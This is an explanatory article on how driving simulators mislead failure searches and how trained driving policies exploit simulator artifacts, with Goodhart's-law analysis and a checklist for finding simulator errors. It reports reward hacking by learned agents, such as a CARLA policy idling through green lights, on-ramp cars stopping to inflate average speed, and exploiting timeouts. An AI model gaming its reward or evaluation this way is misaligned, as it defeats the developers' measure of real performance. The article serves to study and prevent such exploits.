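# Simulator errors in automated driving: spurious failures found by search and driving policies that exploit the simulator

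## How driving simulators are used to test and train automated vehicles

A driving simulator for automated vehicles is a program that computes how a vehicle, its sensors and the surrounding traffic would behave, so that driving software can run on a virtual road. Developers use simulators to look for failures in the software and to train it. Simulation is attractive largely because it can cover far more miles than road testing. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles on real roads to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated vehicle is 20% safer than an average human driver. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had by then reported more than 15 billion simulated miles. Simulation is also routine in robotics generally. In *A Study on the Challenges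 of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020), about 85% of the 82 developers surveyed had used it for testing.

Testing and training both involve optimization, and an optimizer can succeed by exploiting errors in the simulator. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk while two pedestrians tried to cross. A search program controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the sensor noise. It counted a run as a failure if, among other things, a pedestrian and the lead car came within half a meter of each other. The program returned 25 failures, its maximum. In all 25, the lead car stopped well ahead of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved into the car, which no driving software could have avoided.

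The other case comes from training. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a driving policy, which is a function (here a neural network) from what the vehicle observes to what it does. They used CARLA, an open-source 3D simulator that Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, describe as the de facto standard for this kind of research. One of the scoring rules they tried, taken from an earlier planner named Roach, rewards the car at every moment for holding the right speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red, collecting reward with no risk of a collision. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down as it approached a green light, presumably because that made it more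 likely to reach a red one.

The speed reward at a red light is a simulator artifact, meaning an outcome or signal that comes from an error or simplification in the simulator and has no counterpart on the road. Scoring rules count as part of the simulator here. A policy that earns its score through an artifact is exploiting the simulator. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the term "learnable loophole" for this problem in reward functions, and gives the example of an agent that moves in circles to collect reward for progress without ever reaching its goal. The more common term is "reward hacking", which the paper considers unfair to the agent because the agent has correctly optimized a flawed function.

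### The parts of a simulator

The ego vehicle is the simulated vehicle that the software drives. A vehicle dynamics model turns its steering, throttle and brake inputs into a new position and speed. A common choice that needs little computation is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another and works from geometry alone, as if tires never slipped. One developer surveyed by Afzal and colleagues had left out a tire model and found that cornering and hard braking were unrealistic at higher speeds. The photorealistic simulator BeamNG.tech uses a much more detailed model based on soft-body physics, in which the vehicle's structure can bend and deform.

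Sensor rendering produces the camera images and lidar point clouds (laser distance measurements) that the software would receive on a road. Many planning studies skip rendering and give the software the exact positions and speeds of nearby objects. This data can include privileged information, meaning simulator state that a real vehicle's sensors could not supply, such as the exact position of a car hidden behind a truck.

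A simulator needs a model of how other road users behave. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a lightweight 2D simulator built on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. It offers two such models. Log replay moves every road user exactly as recorded, whatever the ego vehicle does. With reactive traffic, other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle and follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still move as recorded, because their behavior is hard to model.

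Scripts define a scenario's road layout, its starting state and the behavior of other road users, using parameters that a tester can vary. Zhong and colleagues distinguish a logical scenario, which gives ranges (an ego speed between 10 and 20 meters per second), from a concrete scenario, which fixes one value (15). A script can also trigger events during a run. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out at a moment that depends on the ego vehicle's speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their policy had learned to anticipate the maneuver and braked early, which delayed the cut-in. The policy had never encountered a late cut-in during training, and it accelerated into the other car.

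The last part is scoring. The CARLA benchmarks use the Driving Score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes its route with two infractions at a factor of 0.65 each (the median factor, according to Jaeger and colleagues) scores 100 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42. nuPlan takes a weighted average of time-to-collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2), and multiplies it by factors for more serious problems such as at-fault collisions. A drive with full marks except for a progress score of 0.6 gets (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16, or 0.875, but a collision with a factor of 0 would reduce that to 0. Such rules have gaps. For example, CARLA does not penalize a vehicle collision that happens while the ego vehicle is stationary. For testing, the most important rule is the oracle, which labels a simulated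 run a failure or a pass.

### One time step

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 10 meters per second, 20 meters behind a car traveling at 8 meters per second, and the simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

1. The simulator gives the driving software its observation, either rendered sensor data or a list of positions and speeds.
2. The software locates the car ahead, predicts where it will go and plans a response. Some systems output pedal and steering commands directly. A nuPlan planner outputs a trajectory, a list of future positions and headings, and nothing guarantees that a real car could drive it. A controller therefore converts the trajectory into feasible acceleration and steering, a step that Karnchanachari and colleagues require partly to "prevent users from cheating".
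3. Say the result is braking at 3 meters per second squared. The dynamics model lowers the ego vehicle's speed to 9.7 meters per second and moves it forward 0.985 meters.
4. The traffic model moves the car ahead by 0.8 meters, which leaves a gap of about 19.8. Any script whose trigger condition now holds starts its event.
5. The scoring rules check for collisions and other infractions and record progress. The next observation starts from the new gap.

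In closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop evaluation, the ego vehicle follows the recorded path, and the score measures only how close the software's proposed trajectory came to the human driver's. Falsification and reinforcement learning both need the closed loop, because a crash usually results from a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation in which the next is made. Log replay closes the loop only partly. If the ego vehicle brakes harder than the human driver did, a replayed car behind it still follows its recorded path and hits it. Traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle reduces these false collisions.

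### Fidelity

Simulation fidelity is the accuracy with which a simulator reproduces sensing, vehicle dynamics and interactions with the environment. Higher fidelity makes simulations slower. In the *SimFusion* experiments (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a single scenario in a high-fidelity simulator (CARLA or BeamNG.tech) took from tens of seconds to several minutes. Low-fidelity counterparts, which simplified the physics or replaced rendered sensor data with exact object positions, ran between 1.8 and 4 times faster.

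How faithful a simulator is depends on the failure being studied, so simulators can't all be ranked on one scale from crude to faithful. CARLA renders streets in detail, but Karnchanachari and colleagues fault it for lacking real-world maps and realistic road users. nuPlan has real maps and recorded traffic, but it simulates the car's motion with a bicycle model, so it is of little use for studying tire grip in a fast bend.

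Simulators can also give opposite results for the same test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-meter road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. A real car might not do what the majority of simulators predict, because two simulators can share an error. Testers therefore check simulated outcomes against a more trusted reference test, such as one run in a higher-fidelity simulator or on a test track. The reproduction rate is the share of simulated failures that also occur in the reference test, and it is only as reliable as that test.

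### Two ways to optimize against a simulator

Falsification is automated search for scenarios in which the system violates a stated safety requirement. The search varies the scenario and keeps the driving software fixed. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco define such a search by the system under test, a domain of allowed scenario parameters, a fitness function that scores each run, and an oracle that converts the score to a pass or fail. For lane keeping, the scenario is a road, the fitness is the car's greatest distance from the center of its lane, and the oracle reports a failure when that distance passes a threshold. The search needs the fitness function because a pass or fail alone doesn't show how close a run came to failure. A run that misses a pedestrian by 0.6 meters and one that misses by 6 meters both pass, but the first is clearly the better place to look next.

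One of the searches in *SimFusion* tests automated emergency braking by varying three parameters: the ego vehicle's target speed, the distance at which a pedestrian starts to cross, and the pedestrian's speed. The program by Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues first simulates 20 combinations spread over the allowed ranges. It then favors the combinations that came closest to a severe collision, mixes their values, randomly perturbs some of them and simulates the results, repeating this process until three hours have passed. Adaptive stress testing, the method behind the crosswalk case, instead chooses disturbances at every time step and searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which brought the method from aircraft to cars, already listed a tighter definition of the events of interest as further work.

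In reinforcement learning the scenarios come from a given supply and the policy changes. The policy drives, the simulator returns a reward r at each time step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, 0.99 in *CaRL*, makes early reward worth slightly more than late reward. Everything the policy learns to want is in r. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the Roach reward with

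rₜ = RCₜ × (product of penalty factors) − T

Here RCₜ is the percentage of the route covered during that step. The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and drop below 1 for lesser violations such as speeding. T is a deduction for collisions and red-light violations, which also end the run. The total route completion is capped at 100 percent, so a car gains no reward by waiting at a green light. Their largest CARLA training run used 300 million samples, while the emergency-braking search used a few hours of scenarios.

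The search and the training algorithm have no information about real roads beyond what the simulator and its designers provide. The search therefore treats a near miss that depends on a pedestrian's absurd behavior the same as one that depends on late braking, and the training algorithm treats reward from an oddly timed traffic light the same as reward from competent driving.

### Simulated outcomes and real outcomes

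Setting the oracle's verdict beside what the same system would do in the corresponding real situation gives four possibilities.

| | Would fail on the road | Would pass on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | Genuine failure | Spurious failure |
| **Passes in simulation** | Missed failure | Correct pass |

A spurious failure makes engineers spend time on a defect that isn't there, and the search uses up simulation runs on similar scenarios. Spurious failures also inflate any crash rate estimated by counting failures. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues treat missed failures, which leave a danger undetected, as the more critical error. Their program uses the fast simulator only where it predicts that the slow one would give the same result, and otherwise runs the slow one.

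Spurious failures are also easier for a tester to find than missed failures, because they are in the list of reported failures, which is often short enough to rerun in a reference test. To find missed failures, a tester would have to search the passes, and there may be many thousands of those. A reproduction rate doesn't measure missed failures because it covers only the reported failures in the top row of the table.

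The crosswalk case does not fit neatly into the table. If the "corresponding real situation" includes a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car, the same collision would happen to a real car, so the failure is genuine, though unavoidable. If it includes only a crosswalk and people who want to cross, the failure is spurious, because hardly anyone would walk into a stopped car. A tester has to decide which real situation the scenario represents before labeling the failure, and has to ask separately whether the ego vehicle could have done better.

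The policy that waited at green lights was easy to expose because a parked car completes none of its route, which lowers its Driving Score. But when the same simulator artifact raises both the training reward and the test score, the policy passes in the simulator where it learned the exploit, and the failure first appears in a reference test or on the road.

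## Why stronger optimization finds more simulator errors

A search that keeps the scenarios with the worst simulated outcomes tends to keep the ones where the simulator overstates the danger. To see why, write the simulated severity of a scenario as

g = f + e

where f is the true severity (how badly the system would do in the corresponding real situation) and e is the simulator's error. The search has access only to g. Suppose it keeps every scenario with g above some threshold t, and suppose that f and e are independent. A scenario with true severity f then passes the threshold only if e is greater than t − f. Whatever f is, the average of e over those cases can't be lower than its average over all cases. The scenarios that pass therefore have larger errors, on average, than the scenarios the search started with. This happens even if the simulator is unbiased, with errors that average out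 to zero.

The equation also describes policy training, where g is a policy's simulated score, f is the score it would earn on the road, and e is the part of g that comes from simulator artifacts.

How much harm the selection does depends on how often errors of each size occur. Two simulators with different error distributions illustrate this. In both, f follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the search draws scenarios at random and reports the one with the highest g.

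### A small error in every scenario

Let e also follow a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The variances of f and e are 1 and 0.25, so the variance of g is 1.25. For normal variables, the error's expected share of any given score equals its share of the variance, which is 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

After 100 trials, the highest g averages about 2.8, of which 0.56 is error. After 10,000 trials, it averages about 4.3, of which 0.86 is error. The stronger search returns more error, but error is still 20% of g, and the true severity of the top result rises from about 2.2 to 3.4.

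*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a more general version in which f and e can be correlated. If the simulator overstates severe situations more than mild ones, the error's share is larger. For example, with a covariance of 0.25 between f and e, the paper's formula gives 29% instead of 20%.

### A large error in a few scenarios

Now suppose e is zero except in 1 scenario in 5,000, where an artifact adds 10 to the score. True severities above 5 hardly ever occur, so if the search tries a scenario with an artifact, the highest score will almost always come from an artifact. The chance that n trials include at least one such scenario is 1 − (1 − 1/5000)ⁿ.

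| Scenarios tried | Chance that the top result is an artifact | Average true severity of the top result (rare artifact) | Average true severity of the top result (small error everywhere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 1.0 | 3.4 |

When artifacts are rare, increasing the search from 1,000 to 10,000 trials raises the top result's simulated score but lowers its true severity. An artifact can occur in any scenario, including a harmless one, so the top result is often a fairly ordinary scenario whose score the artifact has raised by 10 points. True severity partly recovers by 100,000 trials, when the search can pick the most severe of about 20 scenarios with artifacts, but it still averages just under 1.9, lower than after 100 trials.

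Mathematicians describe this difference by the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, so enormous errors are uncommon but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is about training language models, but two of its theorems apply to any sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the candidates that pass falls back to the average over all candidates, which is no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those that pass grows without limit. An artifact worth exactly 10 is bounded, so it doesn't have a heavy tail, but it has a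 similar effect over the budgets in the table.

Capping the score limits how much one artifact can add to it, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome in their setting. But an artifact and a genuine crash can both get the maximum score, in which case the search ranks them equally.

Real searches, such as the emergency-braking search in *SimFusion*, build on the highest-scoring scenarios so far instead of drawing scenarios at random. If scores rise gradually toward an artifact, such a search may reach it in far fewer than 5,000 trials and then spend much of its remaining time on similar scenarios. If the scenarios around the artifact have ordinary scores, the search has little advantage over random sampling.

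### Exploits from outside driving

Artifacts this large do occur. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly keep the best candidates and alter them at random. Several of the algorithms exploited errors in simulated physics.

In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm designed soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The algorithm produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The physics engine pushed these cells back out, which added energy that let the robots vibrate across the floor.

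In another example, from 1997, the task was to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier without putting too much force on the plane or the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force too large for the computer's number format, so it overflowed and sometimes registered as zero, which earned a perfect score.

Fixing one error may only expose another. A team of physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution with every atom at the same point in space. They patched their energy model to forbid this, and the next solution violated a different physical law.

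Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how common such exploits are. But the physicists' energy model had been well vetted and still failed on inputs nobody had thought to try.

### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

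- **Regressional:** Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Their model is the true goal plus a normal error, as in the first worked case, and they consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.
- **Extremal:** Selection reaches a region where the usual relation between measure and goal breaks down. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for.
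- **Causal:** Someone acts on the world in a way that changes the measure without improving the goal, like a teacher who alters test scores.
- **Adversarial:** Another agent, with goals of its own, undermines the measure. This includes the "cobra effect", after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law apply to a failure search that chooses scenario parameters, because the search selects among scenarios but doesn't create the simulator's artifacts. The extremal variant applies when artifacts occur at extreme parameter values, where the simulator's simplifications no longer hold. For example, a kinematic bicycle model is inaccurate in a fast bend.

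Policy training is subject to both of these and also to the causal variant, because in closed-loop simulation a policy's actions affect what the scoring rules measure. The CARLA policy that slowed down before green lights is an example. The cobra effect matches policy training even more closely. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, a designer sets an incentive, and the agent raises the measure through a cause the designer overlooked. They class this as adversarial, although a policy can do it without any goal beyond its reward.

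Adaptive stress testing has features of both. It is a failure search, but when it made a pedestrian walk into a stopped car, it reduced the measured distance directly, as in the causal variant.

Decision analysts call the regressional effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. Its example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 30 such options, it would be about 2.0. A tester who reruns the worst simulated crash in a better simulator should likewise expect a milder result, even if neither simulator has a bug.

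Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how large true values and errors tend to be. In the first worked case, the correction multiplies every score by 0.8. This lowers the scores but keeps their order, so the highest-scoring scenario is still the best guess at the most severe one.

In the second case the correction changes the order. A score above about 5.9 is more likely to come from an artifact than from true severity, so a scenario that scores 5 should rank above one that scores 10. But to calculate this, a tester has to know roughly how common and how large the artifacts are, and can't account for artifacts nobody knows about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) draws the same contrast, suggesting that Bayesian reasoning can handle the regressional variant, while the extremal one is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply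 as optimization increases.

### What happens as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit errors more. They trained agents on a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants, and evaluated them on the true reward.

In one experiment, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and a learned policy controls the acceleration of the automated cars. The true reward favors short commutes and little acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent.

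Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed highway traffic, while larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down. Stopping them can raise the proxy, average speed. If, hypothetically, 20 highway cars and one merging car all drive at 25 meters per second, the average is 25. If the merging car instead stops on the ramp and never arrives, and the other 20 speed up to 28, the average rises to about 26.7.

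Pan and colleagues varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, proxy reward tended to rise and true reward to fall. In some environments, the policy switched to a different strategy at a particular size and true reward dropped suddenly, which they call a phase transition. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop.

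Factors other than size also lowered the true reward. When the traffic policy could choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In an Atari game, longer training at first raised both rewards but later lowered the true one.

This pattern was not universal, as true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and four of those five had a phase transition. In the Atari game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally did better on both, but some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing. That bug is an error in the simulator's code, whereas the merging result comes from a poorly chosen score. In the traffic experiments,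 the true reward also came from the simulator, so those experiments couldn't detect errors in how the simulated cars behaved.

Newer results mostly add theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy in an astronomical amount of detail. It also proves that a suitable proxy can improve on current performance if the agent's capability is limited enough. This resembles the rare-artifact table, where 1,000 trials gave a better result than 100 or 10,000. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a reward into a true and a spurious part, much like f and e, and shows that the spurious part can dominate as optimization gets stronger. In its small example, optimization lowers the true success rate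 even though the reward looked predictive during training.

A small flaw is sometimes enough for a policy to exploit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy attaches a small reward to an intermediate step, and the best policy under that proxy is to stay at that step forever. The CARLA policy that waited through green lights did much the same thing. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports that a standard learning algorithm found two ways to exploit a faulty sensor in a tiny simulated world.

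This evidence about driving is indirect, because the proofs depend on idealized assumptions and the gridworld is far simpler than CARLA. More training also doesn't always make an exploit worse, as shown by the *CaRL* policies that eventually stopped waiting at green lights.

### Whether a roughly correct simulator ranks scenarios correctly

One objection is that a search only needs scenarios ranked correctly by severity, not exact severity values, and a roughly correct simulator should rank the most dangerous ones first.

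This is true when the scenarios differ enough. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler recalculated the three-option example with different gaps between the true values, keeping the standard deviation of the errors at 1. Choosing the highest estimate picks the best option 50% of the time with a gap of 0.4, 73% with a gap of 1, and 98% with a gap of 3. The expected disappointment falls from 0.85 with no gap to 0.07 with a gap of 3. So a search can distinguish a high-speed collision from an uneventful drive even with a crude simulator.

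But a search through thousands of scenarios compares many that are similar in severity. In the first worked case, the correlation between simulated and true severity is 0.89 over all scenarios but only about 0.53 among the top 1%. The simulator separates severe scenarios from mild ones quite well, but it is much less reliable at identifying the worst of the severe ones.

Overall correlation can also be misleading. It is 0.99 in the rare-artifact simulator, higher than in the simulator with a small error everywhere, because one bad scenario in 5,000 hardly affects an average over all of them. A developer who validated both simulators on a few hundred ordinary scenarios would probably prefer the rare-artifact simulator, even though its top result after 10,000 trials is an artifact 86% of the time.

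El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rough rule for how narrowly one can safely select when errors have heavy tails. If the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Picking the single worst of 10,000 scenarios means selecting the top 0.01%, which is 100 times narrower than the top 1%.

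Pan and colleagues found the same problem in trained policies. Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their environments, often strongly, but agents still exploited the difference. The exception was the on-ramp experiment, where the correlation was negative. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a standard definition counts a proxy as "hackable" if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. Meeting that definition doesn't by itself show that training will produce a harmful policy.

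The objection therefore holds for coarse sorting, provided that the search cannot reach any large artifacts. A tester can use a fast simulator to discard the clearly mild half of the scenarios, then examine the rest more carefully. Trusting the single highest score is much riskier, and if the simulator has rare, large errors, the risk grows with the number of trials. If the top results reproduce less often as the search budget grows, the simulator may have such errors, since small errors everywhere would not be expected to cause that decline.

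## Listing the simulator's exploitable errors before the search begins

Rare, large simulator errors do the most damage to a search, but ordinary driving seldom triggers them, so a tester has to look for them deliberately. Finding them before the search takes less work than diagnosing each odd crash by hand afterwards. A tester can list the simulator's errors in five steps.

1. Write down the exact configuration: simulator version, maps, vehicle models, sensors, scenario scripts and scoring rules. Then collect the errors other users have reported. The simulator's issue tracker is one source, and reviews are another. For example, *Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (2023) covers critical issues in actively maintained open-source driving simulators.
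2. For each part of the simulator, write down rules that always hold on a real road, such as "two solid objects never occupy the same space".
3. Turn each rule into an automatic check. Run it on ordinary drives, then at the extreme values of every parameter the search may vary. The emergency-braking search described earlier has three parameters, so it has only eight combinations of extremes.
4. For each violation, record where it occurs, how large it is, and whether it creates spurious failures, hides real ones or gives a trained policy unearned reward.
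5. Fix the error, exclude the scenarios it affects, or flag the affected runs. Leave the checks running during the search, and repeat the inventory after every simulator update.

### Simulator bugs that looked like driving bugs

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, had to separate simulator errors from driving errors after their search. Their program, DriveFuzz, tests driving software in CARLA by fuzzing, which means running a program on many randomly altered inputs and watching for errors. It starts from a map with a start point and a destination. In each cycle it adds a road user or an invisible slippery patch, then simulates several variants in which it has altered the new element or the weather. The oracle reports a failure if the car collides, speeds, leaves its lane, runs a red light or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason.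 If no variant fails, DriveFuzz keeps the one with the lowest score and builds on it in the next cycle:

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

Here d is the smallest distance to another road user and c is a weight that the tester sets. To rule out impossible scenarios, DriveFuzz places road users at least a few meters apart at the start and limits their speed.

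Kim and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and Behavior Agent, a simpler one that comes with CARLA. They found 33 new bugs: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA itself. Developers had confirmed ten of them by publication, including two of the CARLA bugs. The count of 30 for the driving systems is somewhat generous, because four are failures to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind.

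All three CARLA bugs first appeared as driving failures. In one case, Autoware drifted wide on a left turn and crashed into a building. The recorded commands showed Autoware steering harder and harder to the left, but CARLA had not applied them properly. In another case, the car got stuck behind gas tanks because CARLA's map listed a blocked dead end as a valid lane. The third bug was that CARLA occasionally gave inconsistent results. Kim and colleagues traced each failure to its cause by replaying the recorded data and checking sensing, perception, planning and control in turn.

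Three bugs out of 33 is 9%, but this is a share of distinct bugs, not of failures. A single simulator bug can cause many spurious failures.

A few short tests would look for errors like these in advance:

- **Control commands:** Hold the front wheels at a fixed angle at low speed and measure the circle that the car drives. Its radius should be close to the wheelbase divided by the tangent of the steering angle. For a wheelbase of 2.9 meters and an angle of 10 degrees, that is 16.4 meters.
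- **Maps:** Move a car-sized box along every lane and list each solid object it touches.
- **Repeatability:** Run a handful of scenarios ten times each with identical inputs. If a scenario's outcome flips in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of showing it.

Lack of repeatability is a common problem in robotics simulation. One developer surveyed by Afzal and colleagues said that "the same starting conditions must produce absolutely identical results". If they don't, a tester who reruns a failed test after a fix and sees it pass can't tell whether the fix worked.

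### Wrong sizes and undetected collisions

CARLA gives incorrect bounding-box dimensions (extents) for static objects, according to Gerstenecker and colleagues, who had to replace the wrong values in their training data. Many planners rely on these boxes to decide where there is room to drive. If a box is smaller than its object, the planner may clip the object while driving through space that its input showed as clear. If the box is larger, the planner may refuse a gap that is wide enough. A tester can check for these errors by comparing each box with the outermost points of the object's 3D model, which has to be done only once per object type.

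CARLA's collision sensor can also miss a crash. In one run described in *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the right corner of a car hit the rear wheel of a bicycle and the bicycle fell over, but the simulator reported no collision. The simulator did report a collision in another run with the car and bicycle at nearly the same positions and speeds. CARLA's developers confirmed all the missed collisions that Fu and colleagues found.

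Missed collisions are rare. When Fu and colleagues gave DriveFuzz an oracle that could recognize them, missed collisions made up less than 0.03% of the collision scenarios it found. But a policy in training may drive past the same kind of bicycle millions of times, and it receives no penalty for a collision that goes unreported.

The check in *ICSFuzz* computes how much the bounding boxes of the ego vehicle and the other object overlap. If the overlap reaches a threshold and the sensor reports no collision, the simulator has missed one. The threshold should be above zero because boxes only approximate the vehicles' shapes, so their corners can overlap without the vehicles touching. A tester can add the reverse check, which flags any reported collision between boxes that are clearly apart. Both checks need correct box dimensions, so the size check has to come first.

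### Tire forces beyond the friction limit

A car accelerates, brakes and turns through the grip of its tires. On a flat road, ignoring aerodynamic forces, its total horizontal acceleration can't exceed μg, where g is 9.8 meters per second squared and μ is the friction coefficient, which is typically a little below 1 on dry asphalt. The check is therefore

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

where aₓ is the acceleration along the car's direction of travel and a_y is the sideways acceleration. Most simulators already log both. DriveFuzz, for instance, computes aₓ/g at every frame and counts a value of 0.6 or more as a hard acceleration.

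Suppose a car takes a bend with a radius of 30 meters at 20 meters per second. Its sideways acceleration is 20²/30, or 13.3 meters per second squared, which is 1.36 g. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.9, a real car would slide above about 16 meters per second. A kinematic bicycle model without a separate limit on sideways acceleration would follow the bend perfectly.

Separate limits on braking and cornering can still let a simulated car exceed the tires' total grip. A car that brakes at 0.7 g while cornering at 0.7 g satisfies both limits, but its combined acceleration is 0.99 g, more than the tires can supply at a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.9.

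This error mostly hides failures, since the simulated car stays on the road where a real one would leave it. A trained policy can learn to rely on grip that a real car wouldn't have. The error also prevents the search from finding any failure that involves slipping. On a slippery patch, Behavior Agent kept applying more torque while its wheels spun, then lurched forward and lost control when the tires gripped again. DriveFuzz could find this bug only because CARLA simulates reduced friction.

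### Scenery that trips perception

A simulated image or point cloud can contain something that a real sensor would hardly ever record. One of the Autoware bugs may be an example, although its cause is the shape of the road and not the way CARLA renders it. At the bottom of a steep hill, where the car still pointed downward but the road ahead was flat, Autoware mistook the road for an obstacle and stopped for good. Its developers confirmed the bug, but Kim and colleagues note that triggering it requires a downward slope of more than 30 degrees that flattens abruptly. A 30-degree slope is a grade of about 58%, far steeper than ordinary public roads. The weakness in Autoware is real, but a crash or blockage on this hill is little evidence of how often it would matter.

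To find perception errors caused by the simulator, a tester can compare the perception system's output with the simulator's exact object positions during ordinary drives and map where the errors occur. Errors that cluster at one spot or around one object model are suspicious. The tester can then change only the suspect element, such as a texture, the lighting or the slope, and render the same moment again. If the error disappears, the tester can check whether the original version resembles anything in real sensor recordings. The tester can also run the perception system on real images of the same kind of object. If it handles real cones but fails on simulated ones, the error probably comes from the simulator's cones.

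### Scripts that the ego vehicle can influence

A script that starts an event when the ego vehicle reaches a certain speed or position gives a policy some control over the test, as with CARLA's parked car. Some pedestrians in CARLA start to cross only when the ego vehicle comes close, so a cautious planner that stops for a waiting pedestrian can end up in a deadlock. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided this by showing their policy only pedestrians who were already moving, but this also removed information that a careful driver would use.

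CARLA ends such standoffs with a four-minute timeout, then releases the ego vehicle to continue the route. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that a car could exploit this after a crash by waiting until the scenario times out and CARLA removes the other road users. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the score by 0.7 for a timeout, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so waiting lowers the score less than another collision would. However, CARLA also ends the route if the car takes no action for 180 seconds, so a car waiting out the four minutes would have to keep making small movements.

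The tester runs every script with a few simple drivers in place of the tested software. One drives at the speed limit, one at half the limit, one at one and a half times the limit, and one stops just short of the trigger point. For each run, the tester logs whether and when the event starts and which objects disappear. An event that one of these drivers can delay or prevent belongs in the inventory. Fixing the start time in advance removes the ego vehicle's influence on when the event starts, but a slow car may then arrive after the event is over. Varying the trigger at random keeps the encounter and makes it harder to predict.

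Road users that behave unrealistically throughout a run belong in the inventory too, but a check on single events won't find most of them.

### Gaps in the scoring rules

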